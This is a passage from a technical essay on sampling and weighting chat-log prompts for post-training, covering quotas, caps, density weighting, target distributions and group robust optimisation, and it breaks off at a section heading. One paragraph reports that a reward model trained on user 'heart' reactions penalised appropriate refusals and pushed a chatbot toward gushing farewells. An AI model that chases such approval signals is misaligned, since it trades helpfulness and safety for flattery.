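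Labels may still change when a new labelling model applies the same written definitions differently. A more serious objection is that a taxonomy can only count the uses its designers thought of. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella point out that OpenAI's "Practical Guidance" category combines questions about symptoms with questions about religious practice. When they clustered each country's conversations, they found distinct groups for Urdu–English translation in Pakistan, religious questions in Nigeria and Pakistan, and self-reflection in Brazil. The participants did paid online tasks and don't represent their countries, but their conversations are enough to show that the taxonomy hid some uses.

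A catch-all category doesn't solve this, because it holds only prompts that fit nowhere else. Yan and colleagues include "Other/Unknown" among their seven topics, but a question about religious practice fits "Practical Guidance" well, so nobody would think to look for it elsewhere.

Discovered clusters can reveal such uses, but they are harder to audit because their boundaries depend on the data and the random seed, and a model names them afterwards. Clio can also produce several clusters for the same behaviour, so a developer who gave every cluster an equal quota would count that behaviour several times. A missing cluster is weak evidence that a behaviour is absent, because the relevant prompts could be scattered among other clusters. Tamkin and colleagues therefore treat Clio's output as leads that need further checking.

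Many teams combine the two approaches. *AI in the Enterprise* (2026), a study of Microsoft's workplace chatbot, built its taxonomy by merging categories from product managers with intents that a model had found in WildChat. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) used Urania to cluster requests to Google's image generator and had a model answer the same multiple-choice questions about every conversation.

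Fixed strata are a better basis for rebalancing quotas than clusters, especially for languages and serious risks, where someone may have to explain why a group received its share. Clustering is more useful for checking what those strata contain. If a cluster of overdose messages keeps appearing inside the medicine stratum, the developer can define that group, test the definition on labelled prompts, and make the group a separate stratum.

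## Deciding how much each group counts

Once a developer has sorted a log into groups, each group needs a share of the prompt set. Some developers set these shares explicitly. Others deduplicate and train on whatever is left, which sets the shares implicitly.

### Deletion as weighting

Suppose a prompt occurs $n$ times in a log and a developer keeps one copy at random. Each copy has a 1 in $n$ chance of surviving, so on average it counts $1/n$ as much as a prompt that occurs once. Keeping all $n$ copies and multiplying the loss on each by $1/n$ would have the same effect, provided the copies have the same answer. Deduplication therefore gives every group of duplicates the same total weight, whatever its size. Zhou and Li did this when they clustered their test prompts by embedding and kept one per cluster, so a question with 40 wordings would count as much as a question with one.

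Filtering out a prompt sets its weight to zero. Zhou and Li also discarded every prompt that contained "you are", "you're" or "imagine", to remove those that assign the model a role. That may do little damage to curated test prompts, but on a chat log it would also remove messages such as "I think you're wrong about the dose".

Deleting some prompts raises the share of all the others. If a developer keeps only one use of the image template and one copy of the jailbreak script, the invented log shrinks from 100,000 prompts to 68,002. Disclosures of suicidal thoughts then make up 0.15% of the set instead of 0.10%, although their number hasn't changed.

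### Group size raised to a power

A single rule covers both of these extremes, keeping every copy and keeping one per group, along with everything between them. If group $k$ has $n_k$ prompts, its share of the prompt set is

$$p_k=\frac{n_k^{\alpha}}{\sum_j n_j^{\alpha}} ,$$

where the developer chooses $\alpha$, usually between 0 and 1. With $\alpha=1$ the shares match the traffic, and with $\alpha=0$ all groups get the same share. The value 0.5 gives the square-root rule, under which a group four times as large as another gets twice the share. The next section covers the argument that a square-root rule can be optimal.

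The image template in the invented log has 300 times as many prompts as the disclosures. Its share is 300 times as large at $\alpha=1$, about 17 times as large at $\alpha=0.5$, and the same at $\alpha=0$. With a budget of 10,000 prompts, the quotas are as follows:

| Group (invented log) | Prompts in the log | α = 1 | α = 0.5 | α = 0 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Image template | 30,000 | 3,000 | 2,374 | 1,429 |
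| Homework | 20,000 | 2,000 | 1,938 | 1,429 |
| Coding | 15,000 | 1,500 | 1,679 | 1,429 |
| Greetings | 5,000 | 500 | 969 | 1,429 |
| Jailbreak script | 2,000 | 200 | 613 | 1,429 |
| Other | 27,900 | 2,790 | 2,289 | 1,429 |
| Disclosures | 100 | 10 | 137 | 1,429 |

Lowering $\alpha$ gives every small group more weight, whether or not it should have more. The square-root rule depends only on group size, so it almost doubles the number of greetings and triples the number of copies of the jailbreak script.

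The log contains only 100 disclosures, so the developer can't fill the quotas set by the two lower values of $\alpha$. (With this budget, the shortage begins when $\alpha$ drops below about 0.56.) The developer could repeat prompts, which at $\alpha=0$ means using each disclosure about 14 times, or could write or generate new ones. A third option is to use the 100 that exist and divide the remaining places among the other six groups, which would each get 1,650 at $\alpha=0$.

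For any $\alpha$ below 1, the result also depends on how finely the developer has divided the log. Splitting a group into $m$ equal parts multiplies its total of $n^\alpha$ by $m^{1-\alpha}$. Suppose the developer divides the 27,900 "other" prompts into 100 topics of 279 each, without changing the log itself. Under the square-root rule, those prompts go from 23% of the set to 75%, and the quota for disclosures falls from 137 to 45. At $\alpha=1$ the split would make no difference, which is an advantage for developers who don't trust their clusters.

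Several recent selection methods keep $\alpha=1$. *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence* (2026) divides instructions into k-means clusters, gives each cluster a quota in proportion to its size, and fills each quota with the instructions to which a model's sampled answers differ most. The quotas are meant to stop this divergence score from selecting only from a few dense regions. Each cluster keeps its share of the data, while the score changes the mix within it.

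*Quality over Quantity* (2026) uses the same kind of quota to select examples of Verilog, a language for designing chips, and proves that the result stays close to the original proportions. If there are $K$ clusters and $N$ selected examples, the differences between each cluster's old and new share add up to at most

$$\frac{2K}{N} .$$

With the paper's 100 clusters and about 5,500 examples, the bound is 0.036, so at most 1.8% of the set is in the wrong cluster. A set can satisfy the bound and still lose a small cluster completely, so the paper overstates the result when it describes it as a guarantee that sampling preserves structural diversity. If we sample 400 prompts from the invented log, the disclosures' quota is 0.4, which rounds to zero. The total change in shares is then only 0.002, while the bound allows 0.035.

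Rounding also causes a smaller problem, since the quotas in the table add up to 9,999 at $\alpha=0.5$ and 10,003 at $\alpha=0$. *OnceSelect* (2026), a method for choosing image-and-text training examples, avoids this with the largest-remainder rule, which rounds every quota down and then gives the leftover places to the clusters with the largest fractional parts. It also caps each quota at the number of examples in the cluster. The cap hardly matters for proportional quotas, since selecting 15% of the data takes about 15% of each cluster, but it would matter a great deal at $\alpha=0$.

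### What uneven weights cost

A developer could train on the whole log instead of drawing 10,000 prompts, weighting each prompt in group $k$ by $n_k^{\alpha-1}$. At $\alpha=0$, one disclosure weighs as much as 300 image prompts.

Statisticians measure the cost of such uneven weights with the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} ,$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of prompt $i$. To see where this comes from, suppose that each prompt gives an independent, noisy indication of how to adjust the model, with variance $\sigma^2$. The weighted average of these indications has variance

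$$\sigma^2\,\frac{\sum_i w_i^2}{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}=\frac{\sigma^2}{n_{\text{eff}}} ,$$

which is the variance of a plain average over $n_{\text{eff}}$ prompts. If all 100,000 prompts have equal weight, the effective sample size is 100,000. If a single prompt has all the weight, it is 1.

For the invented log, the effective sample size is about 76,000 under the square-root rule ($\alpha=0.5$) and about 4,500 under equal shares ($\alpha=0$). The square-root rule therefore loses about a quarter of the log's statistical precision, while equal shares lose more than 95% of it. Much of the loss under equal shares comes from the disclosures. Without them, the effective sample size at $\alpha=0$ would be about 40,600.

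A seventh of the training weight would rest on 100 messages. If five of them had bad answers, those five would carry 0.7% of the total weight, compared with 0.005% at $\alpha=1$. Any accidental pattern in the 100, such as a slang word that several writers used, would also count for much more than it should.

Despite this loss, the model still trains on all 100 disclosures, and they have far more influence than before. The overall average becomes less precise, which a developer may reasonably accept in exchange for better answers in emergencies. However, a larger weight adds no new information about how people describe being suicidal.

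A developer can apply a weight of 14 by sampling a disclosure 14 times, which spreads its influence over many small adjustments to the model, or by multiplying its loss by 14, which concentrates that influence in one large adjustment. In supervised fine-tuning, repeatedly sampling the same prompt and answer may lead the model to memorise the answer's wording. In reinforcement learning, the model writes a new answer each time but still trains on only 100 situations.

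The formula has a serious flaw for chat logs because it treats all prompts as independent. It therefore gives the raw log the best possible score, even though the log includes 30,000 uses of one template. Suppose those 30,000 prompts carry only as much information as 300 independent ones. The effective sample size then becomes about 3,300 at $\alpha=1$, 5,000 at $\alpha=0.5$ and 3,500 at $\alpha=0$. The square-root rule now does best because it reduces the weight of the repetitive group without giving too much weight to the smallest. A different assumption about the template would change the order again, so a developer needs to estimate how repetitive each group is before this calculation is of much use.

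### Caps and floors

A cap limits how many prompts one user, template or group may contribute, and doesn't affect those below the limit. OpenAI used one for InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow instructions, whose prompts came from the Playground, a web page where customers could try the models. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) gives the cap as 200 prompts per user ID in its main text and roughly 200 per organisation in an appendix. An organisation with 50 users could contribute 10,000 prompts under the per-user cap, but only about 200 under the per-organisation cap. OpenAI also treated prompts that shared a long opening as duplicates.

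The effect of a cap on prompts per user depends on how the prompts are spread across users. In the invented log, a cap of 200 would cut the image prompts to 2,400 if they came from a dozen accounts, but would remove none if 30,000 people had sent one each.

*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) treated heavy users more harshly. It trained a model on WildChat users' requests and complaints, and discarded every user with more than 100 conversations because such accounts often belong to programs. A user with 100 conversations can therefore contribute all of them, while a user with 101 contributes none. A cap would have kept 100 from both. Discarding the whole account makes sense if a script runs it, since keeping 100 scripted prompts is hardly better than keeping 1,000, but the rule also removes the most active human users.

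They also required at least three conversations per user, to have enough history to infer each person's preferences. That made sense for their purpose, but in a general prompt set it would exclude someone who used the chatbot only once, in an emergency.

To test whether variety among users matters, Jin and colleagues compared a model trained on data from 1,268 users, who had each contributed a few interactions, with one trained on the same amount of data from ten users. The first model did better when a language model judged its answers to other WildChat conversations. The judging partly measured how well answers suited the individual user, which favours a model that has learned from many kinds of people. The result supports limiting each user's contribution, but it doesn't help to choose between a cap of 50 and a cap of 200, because the smaller group had only ten users.

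Meta combines caps and floors in the pipeline for its AI characters, which people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe three steps:

1. Filters remove conversations that fail privacy and safety checks.
2. A model computes embeddings for the remaining traffic, and a sampler based on clusters prunes prompts that lie close together, until a chosen proportion is left.
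3. Stratified sampling adjusts the mix to match either the original traffic or targets that the team has set in advance.

In the last step, Meta limits each character to 3% of the conversations. Meta says the cap is meant to balance learning across characters. At least 10% of the samples must be first turns, because a user's first impression depends on the model's opening replies. The team also controls or monitors language and region, the user's aim, conversation length, and prompt quality and difficulty.

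Cutting a group to meet a percentage cap also shrinks the total, so the group has to be cut further than the original total suggests. Suppose the cap is 3% and one character accounts for 20,000 of 100,000 conversations. Cutting that character to 3,000 conversations leaves a total of 83,000, of which it still makes up 3.6%. To reach 3%, the developer has to cut it to about 2,470. Meeting one limit can also break another. If most conversations with that character are short, the cap will remove many first turns and may push them below their 10% floor, so the developer has to recheck every limit after each change.

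Later selection steps can shift the mix again. For reinforcement learning, Nie and colleagues prefer prompts on which the model's answers have low or widely varying scores. They found that a low average score was an unreliable sign of difficulty, since their reward model's scores aren't comparable between prompts and longer conversations can score differently because of style. If scores vary more for one language or type of character than another, selecting for high variation will change the proportions set by earlier steps.

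Capping the largest groups does little for the smallest ones. In the sample of 10,000 prompts drawn at $\alpha=1$ from the invented log, capping the image template at 1,000 frees 2,000 places. If the developer shares these among the other groups in proportion to their size, the number of disclosures rises from 10 to about 13. Setting a minimum share for disclosures is more direct, and a minimum of 1% would bring in all 100. A minimum of 2% would require repeats or new prompts. If the developer uses repeats and checks only the percentage, they might not notice that half the disclosures are copies.

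### T-Tech's comparison of samplers

In *From Production Traffic to Post-Training*, Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues (2026) compared four ways to sample a real log. The log contains internal traffic from a single company, their employer T-Tech, where more than 200 applications send requests to a shared platform. The team drew the sample from about 100,000 queries a month for an internal test of model quality, and used the same method to choose in-house prompts for training. They wanted the sample to be varied but still resemble the traffic, and these aims conflict because a small number of templates dominate the log.

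To measure variety, they represented each prompt by its words, giving rare words more weight, and calculated the average cosine distance between pairs of prompts. To measure resemblance to the traffic, they used the Jensen–Shannon distance. For two sets of shares $p_i$ and $q_i$, with $m_i$ halfway between them, it is

$$D=\sqrt{\frac12\sum_i p_i\log\frac{p_i}{m_i}+\frac12\sum_i q_i\log\frac{q_i}{m_i}} .$$

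The distance is 0 for identical shares and has a maximum of 1 with base-2 logarithms. In the invented log, the square-root shares of the seven groups are about 0.15 from the traffic shares, and equal shares are about 0.40 from them.

Tsymboi and colleagues compared these samplers:

- **Random** sampling gives every query the same chance.
- **Greedy max-min** starts from a random query. At each step it measures how far every remaining query is from its nearest neighbour in the sample, and adds the one with the greatest distance.
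- **#InsTag** is the sampler that Lu and colleagues built on their intention tags. It favours prompts on varied topics.
- **Template-aware** sampling groups queries by template and gives each template a quota in proportion to the square root of its count.

T-Tech developed the template-aware sampler itself. A program splits each prompt into segments based on its formatting, then masks numbers, identifiers and long strings. Locality-sensitive hashing groups prompts whose masked versions are nearly identical, and a majority vote determines each template's fixed text. Within a template, greedy max-min selection chooses prompts by comparing only the contents of the slots, the parts that vary. Tsymboi and colleagues note that this method handles formatting variants better than matching on a fixed opening does, and doesn't merge prompts that happen to start alike.

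The table gives results for three of the samplers. Higher values are better in the variety row, and lower values in the other rows mean a closer match to the traffic.

| Measure | Random | Template-aware | Greedy max-min |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Variety | 0.653 | 0.953 | 0.944 |
| Distance on model queried | 0.001 | 0.122 | 0.403 |
| Distance on prompt length | 0.083 | 0.098 | 0.295 |
| Distance on service | 0.001 | 0.281 | 0.683 |
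| Distance on task type | 0.000 | 0.015 | 0.019 |

The #InsTag sample differed from the traffic by 0.342 on the model queried and by 0.145 on task type, by far the largest task-type shift of the four. Tsymboi and colleagues attribute this to the way #InsTag selects for topical variety, which draws too many prompts from rare categories.

Greedy max-min barely changed the mix of tasks but badly distorted the mix of services. It tends to select queries far from everything else, so an application with unusual prompts will be overrepresented. It also has to select at least one query from each family of templated requests to avoid leaving a gap, so some of the queries it selects are near-duplicates.

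The template-aware sampler was slightly more varied than greedy max-min and much closer to the traffic on every measure except task type, where both were close. This is good evidence for recognising templates before choosing prompts. Tsymboi and colleagues report that the sampler's distance from the traffic on service was 0.281, compared with 0.001 for random sampling, so their figures don't quite support their claim that it is the only method that improves coverage without sacrificing representativeness. Some distance was inevitable because a square-root quota changes the shares by design.

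The comparison doesn't establish how much the square root itself helps, because the template-aware sampler combines square-root quotas with masking and a search for variety inside each template. The team didn't test these separately or try other values of $\alpha$. With proportional quotas, the sample might have been nearly as varied and closer to the traffic. The measure of variety also depends on shared words, so it counts two paraphrases as varied but not two long prompts that differ in one drug name.

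T-Tech's log also differs greatly from a public chatbot's. It consists of work-related requests, mostly in Russian, and over half are classification tasks. When the team labelled a second batch from another period, no task type's share had changed by more than three percentage points, so quotas based on one batch would still have suited the other. A public chatbot's traffic may change much faster. T-Tech's sampler has also not been tested on a log where a few messages matter far more than the rest.

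The chosen in-house prompts made up only about a fifth of T-Tech's general-purpose training mixture, and the rest came from a public Russian collection. A template that made up 10% of the in-house sample would therefore have made up about 2% of the mixture. When developers combine several sources, the split between sources can matter more than the choice of $\alpha$ within one of them.

### Weighting by density

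A developer can avoid drawing boundaries between groups by weighting each prompt according to how crowded its surroundings are. Sachdeva, Coleman and colleagues (2026), in *How to Train Data-Efficient LLMs*, estimate the density around an embedding $y$ as

$$\text{density}(y)=\sum_{x\in D}k_\lambda(x,y) ,$$

where $D$ is the whole collection. The function $k_\lambda$ is large when two embeddings are close and falls towards zero as they move apart, and the bandwidth $\lambda$ sets how quickly it falls. Their sampler then favours texts in sparse regions. Computing the sum exactly would mean comparing every pair, but an approximation makes the method cheaper than clustering.

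Giving less weight to prompts in dense regions is closely related to the power rule. If $n$ prompts form a tight clump far from all others, each has a density of about $n$. Weighting each prompt by one over its density gives the clump a total weight of 1, as at $\alpha=0$, while using one over the square root of the density gives it $\sqrt n$, as at $\alpha=0.5$. Sachdeva and colleagues point out that near-duplicate detection is a coarse version of the same calculation, in which two texts are either close enough to count or not.

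The developer has to choose the bandwidth $\lambda$ instead of a number of clusters, and very small or very large values defeat the purpose. With a very small $\lambda$, each prompt is close only to exact copies of itself, so all prompts without copies get the same weight. A very large $\lambda$ makes every prompt close to every other, so all the weights are equal.

Noise is a more serious problem, because it is sparse too. Sachdeva and colleagues acknowledge that low-density regions contain outliers and noise as well as rare, valuable texts. Suppose 500 of the "other" prompts in the invented log are accidental pastes and random typing, each unlike anything else, with a density of 1. Suppose also that the 100 disclosures resemble one another a little, with a density of 5. Weighting by one over the density gives the noise a total weight of 500 and the disclosures a total of 20, so the noise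 gets 25 times the weight even though it has only five times as many prompts.

Sachdeva and colleagues' experiments also suggest that covering sparse regions isn't enough. They tested 22 ways of choosing web text for pretraining, using models of 60 million and 800 million parameters. Methods that aimed for coverage, including density sampling, often matched training on the full collection. Training on only the texts that a language model rated most informative consistently did better than training on the full collection. None of these experiments used chat prompts, and both models are very small by current standards.

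A developer could remove noise with a quality rating before weighting by density, but the rating would need suitable criteria. The criteria in these experiments are that the text is well formatted, contains usable knowledge of the world and has nothing harmful in it. A message such as "took them all and now I can't stop shaking" meets none of them, so the developer would probably delete it along with the random typing.

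## Which distribution of prompts training should aim at

The weighting rules in the last section turn group sizes into quotas, but to choose among them, a developer needs a target, which sets how much an error in each group counts. The training mix, which sets how many prompts each group supplies, can differ from the target. For example, a developer who cares equally about every conversation may still do best by training on a mix quite unlike the traffic.

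### Four targets

The simplest target is the unmodified traffic, with every conversation counting once. Lowering the average error over this traffic reduces the number of bad answers users receive, and the developer doesn't have to rank anyone's needs. Nie and colleagues hold a version of this view, writing that Meta's selected prompts should ideally represent user traffic proportionally while also steering the model towards the company's goals.

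Another option is to give each intent equal attention, however many people have it. Prompt counts reflect automated scripts and passing fashions as well as people's needs, and next year's mix of prompts is unknown. Xu, Vemuri and colleagues warn in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) that preferences vary with region, language and time, so a fixed dataset may misrepresent the people a model later serves. *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2025) applies equal weighting to whole domains, adding up their errors with equal weights because the aim is a model that does well in many areas.

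A developer who mainly wants to prevent harm can weight each conversation by how much harm a bad answer could do. Otherwise, a clumsy image description counts as much as a callous reply to a suicidal person.

The last target is the error of the group the model serves worst. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) bases this target on the philosopher John Rawls's view that a fair arrangement makes the worst-off group as well off as possible. Rawls also thought such an arrangement would last, because even that group has reason to support it.

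In the invented log, disclosures of suicidal thoughts get 0.1% of the total weight under the traffic target and 14.3% if all seven groups count equally. Under the stakes target, they get 9.1% if a bad answer to a disclosure is 100 times as harmful as a bad answer elsewhere. Under the worst-group target, they get all of the weight if the model performs worst on them, and none otherwise.

### The argument for traffic

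The case for the traffic target rests on three premises:

1. The log shows what users want from the model.
2. Each conversation matters equally.
3. An error costs about the same in every conversation.

If all three hold, the best model is the one with the lowest average error over the log.

Scripts make the log a less reliable guide to what users want. A script's operator can send another 10,000 image prompts with almost no effort, so the volume is weak evidence of how much the operator cares about the answers. If the developer intends to serve the scripts, there is still a good reason to train on their prompts, because the requests will keep arriving and a model that handles them badly will give thousands of bad answers. But if the developer plans to block the scripts, training on their prompts prepares the model for traffic it won't receive.

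If every conversation counts equally, one person with 1,000 conversations gets as much weight as 1,000 people with one each. That may be fair, because someone who relies on a model every day suffers from its faults every day. But it depends on whether the harm accumulates when the same person meets a fault repeatedly. A daily user who notices a fault can learn to work around it, while each of 1,000 new users meets it for the first time.

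The log also leaves out people who stopped asking because the model failed them. In Hashimoto and colleagues' model, each group's size next month is the number of current users who stay plus the number who arrive. Suppose 1,000 new people from each of two groups arrive every month, and the service keeps 90% of the first group's users each month but only 50% of the second's. The groups settle at 10,000 and 2,000 users. The first group's needs then appear five times as common in the log, although equal numbers of people from both groups arrive each month.

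Training on that log can widen the gap. Hashimoto and colleagues simulated a classification task with two groups of equal size, for which the model was at first similarly accurate. Chance differences in accuracy made slightly more people from one group leave, retraining then favoured the other, and after 500 rounds the first group had almost disappeared from the data. *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) finds that a seemingly fair rule can worsen the imbalance if it equalises something between the groups other than what drives people away.

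No one knows what the missing users would have asked, but the developer can compare how often people in each group return after a first conversation. For disclosures, return rates are hard to interpret, because someone who doesn't write again may be better, may have found help elsewhere, or may have given up on getting help.

Crisis conversations contradict the premise that errors are about equally harmful everywhere. A bad answer to a disclosure seems far more than ten times as harmful as one elsewhere, because someone might die. If it were only ten times as harmful, the 100 disclosures would account for just 1% of the possible harm in the invented log, and ignoring stakes would be a tolerable simplification.

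### Users' choices and the developer's judgement

Someone who favours matching real traffic can accept all these objections and still argue that the alternatives are worse, because any departure from traffic replaces users' choices with the developer's judgement. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) make a related argument about judging answers: trained annotators who follow a company's guidelines may not share ordinary users' priorities, so Meta should train its chatbot partly on users' own reactions. They used the heart emoji that users can attach to an answer as their signal. In a live test, the version trained most heavily on this signal received 28% more hearts than the baseline.

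The same work shows that a company that follows its users still has to use its own judgement. Only about 0.1% of messages in real traffic received a heart, so the team raised their share to 10% in the data for the reward model. Hearts were concentrated in areas such as companionship and personal writing, and users often gave them to warm messages at the end of a conversation. The reward model sometimes penalised appropriate refusals, and too much training on it led to farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!". As the team gave hearts more weight, scores for helpfulness and safety fell. Han and colleagues therefore kept separate rewards and prompt sets for helpfulness and safety, and chose the weights themselves.

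Meta's character chatbots also show that a model can fit logged traffic closely without pleasing users. A reward model scored the twelfth version's answers above its predecessor's 70.7% of the time on user traffic, but only 43.7% of the time on conversations from internal testers. When Meta released that version, one of the company's two measures of engagement barely moved and the other fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues concluded that the model had overfitted to the user traffic the reward model was built on. The main fault was probably too much optimisation against an imperfect reward, so this is weak evidence against traffic as a target.

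The objection about judgement is still a serious one, because a developer who is free to reweight prompts for good reasons can also do so for commercial ones. But using the traffic unchanged is also a judgement, because it treats every conversation as having equal stakes and preserves the effects of the developer's earlier choices about price, languages and whom to block.

### An allocation rule

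Once a developer has a target, some simple assumptions are enough to derive the training mix. Let group $k$ have frequency $f_k$ in the traffic and stakes $s_k$, and let the developer train on $m_k$ of its prompts. Suppose the error in each group falls as a power of the number of prompts, and that groups neither help nor harm one another:

$$\text{error}_k=c_k\,m_k^{-\beta} .$$

The constant $c_k$ is larger for groups that are harder to learn, and $\beta$ sets how quickly more prompts reduce the error. The total expected harm is

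$$H=\sum_k f_k\,s_k\,c_k\,m_k^{-\beta} ,$$

and the developer wants to minimise it with a fixed budget of $M$ prompts. One more prompt from group $k$ lowers the harm by about

$$\beta\,f_k\,s_k\,c_k\,m_k^{-(1+\beta)} .$$

At the best allocation this gain is the same for every group. If it weren't, the developer could reduce the harm by taking a prompt from a group with a small gain and adding one to a group with a large gain. Setting the gains equal and solving for $m_k$ gives

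$$m_k=M\,\frac{(f_k s_k c_k)^{1/(1+\beta)}}{\sum_j (f_j s_j c_j)^{1/(1+\beta)}} .$$

*Representation Matters* (Rolf, Worledge and colleagues, 2021) derives the same rule for classifiers but leaves out the stakes. It also adds a constant to each group's error for the part that more data can't remove. The allocation can't affect this constant, so the result is the same.

When stakes and $c$ are equal across groups, this reduces to the last section's rule of raising group size to a power $\alpha$, with $\alpha=1/(1+\beta)$. Setting $\beta=1$ gives the square-root rule. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the best mix approaches the traffic distribution, and as $\beta$ grows, it approaches equal shares for all groups.

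The argument for traffic therefore has a gap even if its three premises are true. The premises imply that every error in the log should count equally, but not that the training mix should match the log. For the invented log with $\beta=1$ and equal stakes, training on the traffic mix gives 32% more error than training on the square-root mix, and training on equal shares gives exactly the same error as the traffic mix.

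Now suppose that disclosures have stakes of 100 and everything else has stakes of 1, still with $\beta=1$ and equal $c$. A budget of 10,000 prompts divides as follows:

| Group (invented log) | Prompts in the log | Frequency × stakes | Quota |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Image template | 30,000 | 30,000 | 2,113 |
| Homework | 20,000 | 20,000 | 1,726 |
| Coding | 15,000 | 15,000 | 1,494 |
| Greetings | 5,000 | 5,000 | 863 |
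| Jailbreak script | 2,000 | 2,000 | 546 |
| Other | 27,900 | 27,900 | 2,038 |
| Disclosures | 100 | 10,000 | 1,220 |

The disclosures get about 12% of the budget, or 1,220 prompts, but the log contains only 100. Repeating them doesn't fill the gap, because $m_k$ counts prompts that each teach the model something new. If the developer uses all 100 and allocates the rest of the budget by the same rule, one more genuine disclosure would reduce the expected harm about 190 times as much as one more prompt from any other group. That ratio suggests how much effort a developer should put into finding or writing more disclosures.

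### How far the assumptions hold

The exponent $\beta$ matters a great deal, and 1 is probably too high. Rolf and colleagues fitted curves to five datasets of images, book reviews and personal records and found exponents between 0.018 and 0.54, with large differences between groups in the same dataset. *LLMs Meet Finance* (2025) fine-tuned small language models on financial tasks with four different amounts of data and found an exponent close to an earlier published figure of 0.095. That estimate may be too low because its formula omits a constant for irreducible error, and this omission tends to make the decline look slower.

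With $\beta=0.1$ and the same stakes, the disclosures' share of the budget falls only from 12.2% to 9.7%, but the benefit of using the best mix falls much more. At $\beta=1$, training on the traffic mix would cause about 16 times as much avoidable harm as training on the best mix. At $\beta=0.1$ it would cause only about 5% more, although the error on disclosures would still be 58% higher. Rolf and colleagues saw a similar pattern in real data, where a wide range of mixes gave nearly the same average error but the errors of individual groups varied considerably.

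These exponents describe errors in classification or text prediction. None of these studies measured how the rate of dangerous replies to suicidal people changes with more examples, and that rate could fall much faster than those errors or hardly at all.

Groups also differ in how hard they are to learn. A model probably needs few examples to master the image template, so its $c$ is small. If that $c$ were a hundredth of the others', the template's quota would shrink from 2,113 prompts to about 261. *DomainPilot* (2026) estimates a separate constant, floor and exponent for each fine-tuning domain from how its error falls during training. It measures the amount of data in training steps, which don't distinguish new prompts from repeated ones. If exponents differ between groups, the formula no longer applies and the developer has to equalise the gains numerically. The best shares then change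 with the size of the budget.

Measurements from one model may not apply to another. *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning* (2024) found that the benefit of more data depends on the fine-tuning method. *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* (2025), which concerns pretraining, found that the best data mix changes with scale.

The most doubtful assumption is that training on one group's prompts neither helps nor harms performance on another's. Rolf and colleagues include a term for general skills that improve with the total number of examples, but it leaves the best shares unchanged because the total is fixed. The best shares do change when the help depends on which groups the prompts come from. Suppose every prompt from another group teaches the model 5% as much about disclosures as a disclosure does. The best quota for disclosures then falls from 1,220 to about 790, because the model already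 learns something about disclosures from the other prompts.

The quotas would also change if training on one group of prompts made the model worse on another. If training on many disclosures made the model treat ordinary sadness as an emergency, for example, each extra disclosure would do some harm that the formula omits. The next section covers the evidence on such effects. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025) finds that the balance between two groups matters more when the model's internal representations of them are further apart, which might help predict these effects. Before deciding how many disclosures it needs, a developer could check how similarly the model represents disclosures and messages about stress.

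The assumption also explains why splitting a group raises its total quota. The formula treats the 100 new subgroups as unrelated, so it gives each one enough prompts for a model to learn that subgroup's subject from scratch.

### Protecting the worst-served group

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, trains a model on the worst-group target directly. Instead of the average error, it minimises

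$$\max_k L_k(\theta) ,$$

where $L_k(\theta)$ is the average loss on group $k$ for a model with parameters $\theta$. In practice, training keeps raising the weight of groups with high loss and lowering that of groups with low loss.

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) found that group DRO often fails in large neural networks. One task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Ordinary training got 82.5% right on average but 65.7% in the worst group, and group DRO raised the worst group only to 66.4%. The network had learned its training examples almost perfectly, so every group's training loss was close to zero and reweighting the groups had little effect. Stopping group DRO training early raised the worst group to 77.7%, with an average of 81.4%.

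This is a serious problem for a group of 100 disclosures. A large model can memorise 100 good answers and have almost no training loss on them while still answering new disclosures badly. Small groups usually have larger gaps between training and test performance, so Sagawa and colleagues suggest adding $C/\sqrt{n_k}$ to each group's loss, where $n_k$ is the group's size and $C$ is a constant. In the invented log, the added term would be 17 times as large for the disclosures as for the image template. A more direct remedy is to hold back some disclosures for testing, though that leaves fewer to train on.

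The worst-group target can also give a difficult group almost the whole budget. Under the power law used above, the worst error is lowest when all groups have equal errors, which requires

$$m_k\propto c_k^{1/\beta} .$$

This formula includes neither frequency nor stakes. A group with twice the $c$ of another gets twice as many prompts at $\beta=1$ and 1,024 times as many at $\beta=0.1$. If the developer counted accidental pastes and random typing as a group, that group might always have the highest error, since such messages have no good answer. Someone therefore has to decide which groups deserve protection, and can multiply each group's error by its stakes before taking the maximum.

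Hashimoto and colleagues designed a method that doesn't require naming the groups. It guards against high loss in every group above a chosen size by giving more weight to examples with high loss. In a test of text autocompletion, it raised minority users' satisfaction. But to cover a group as small as the disclosures, it would have to guard against high loss in any 0.1% of the log, including the 100 most garbled messages.

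*Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Panaganti, Liang et al., 2026) applies group DRO to language models, grouping mathematics problems by how often the model currently solves them. It scores each group by its average loss, so a rare group can gain as much weight as a common one. In three models with up to 8 billion parameters, this raised the share of problems solved within eight attempts by 9% to 13% relative to ordinary training. Mathematics suits the method because a program can check the answers. If a judge wrongly scored compassionate replies to disclosures as failures, disclosures would always look difficult and the method would keep raising their weight.

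Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, offer a compromise for training directly on people's comparisons of answers. They let the group weights move only a limited distance from the groups' shares of the training data. With a limit of 5 percentage points, the weight on the disclosures could rise from 0.1% to at most 5.1%, however badly the model did on them. The method also allows for changes in the prompts and in people's preferences. They prove a bound on the gap between the trained model and the best one that shrinks roughly as $n_{\min}^{-1/4}$, where $n_{\min}$ is the number of examples in the smallest group. If that group has 100 examples, halving the bound would mean increasing it to about 1,600. Reweighting can't make up for that shortage. Rolf and colleagues also found that the advantage of group DRO over ordinary training shrinks once the mix of examples is good.

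### Neyman allocation

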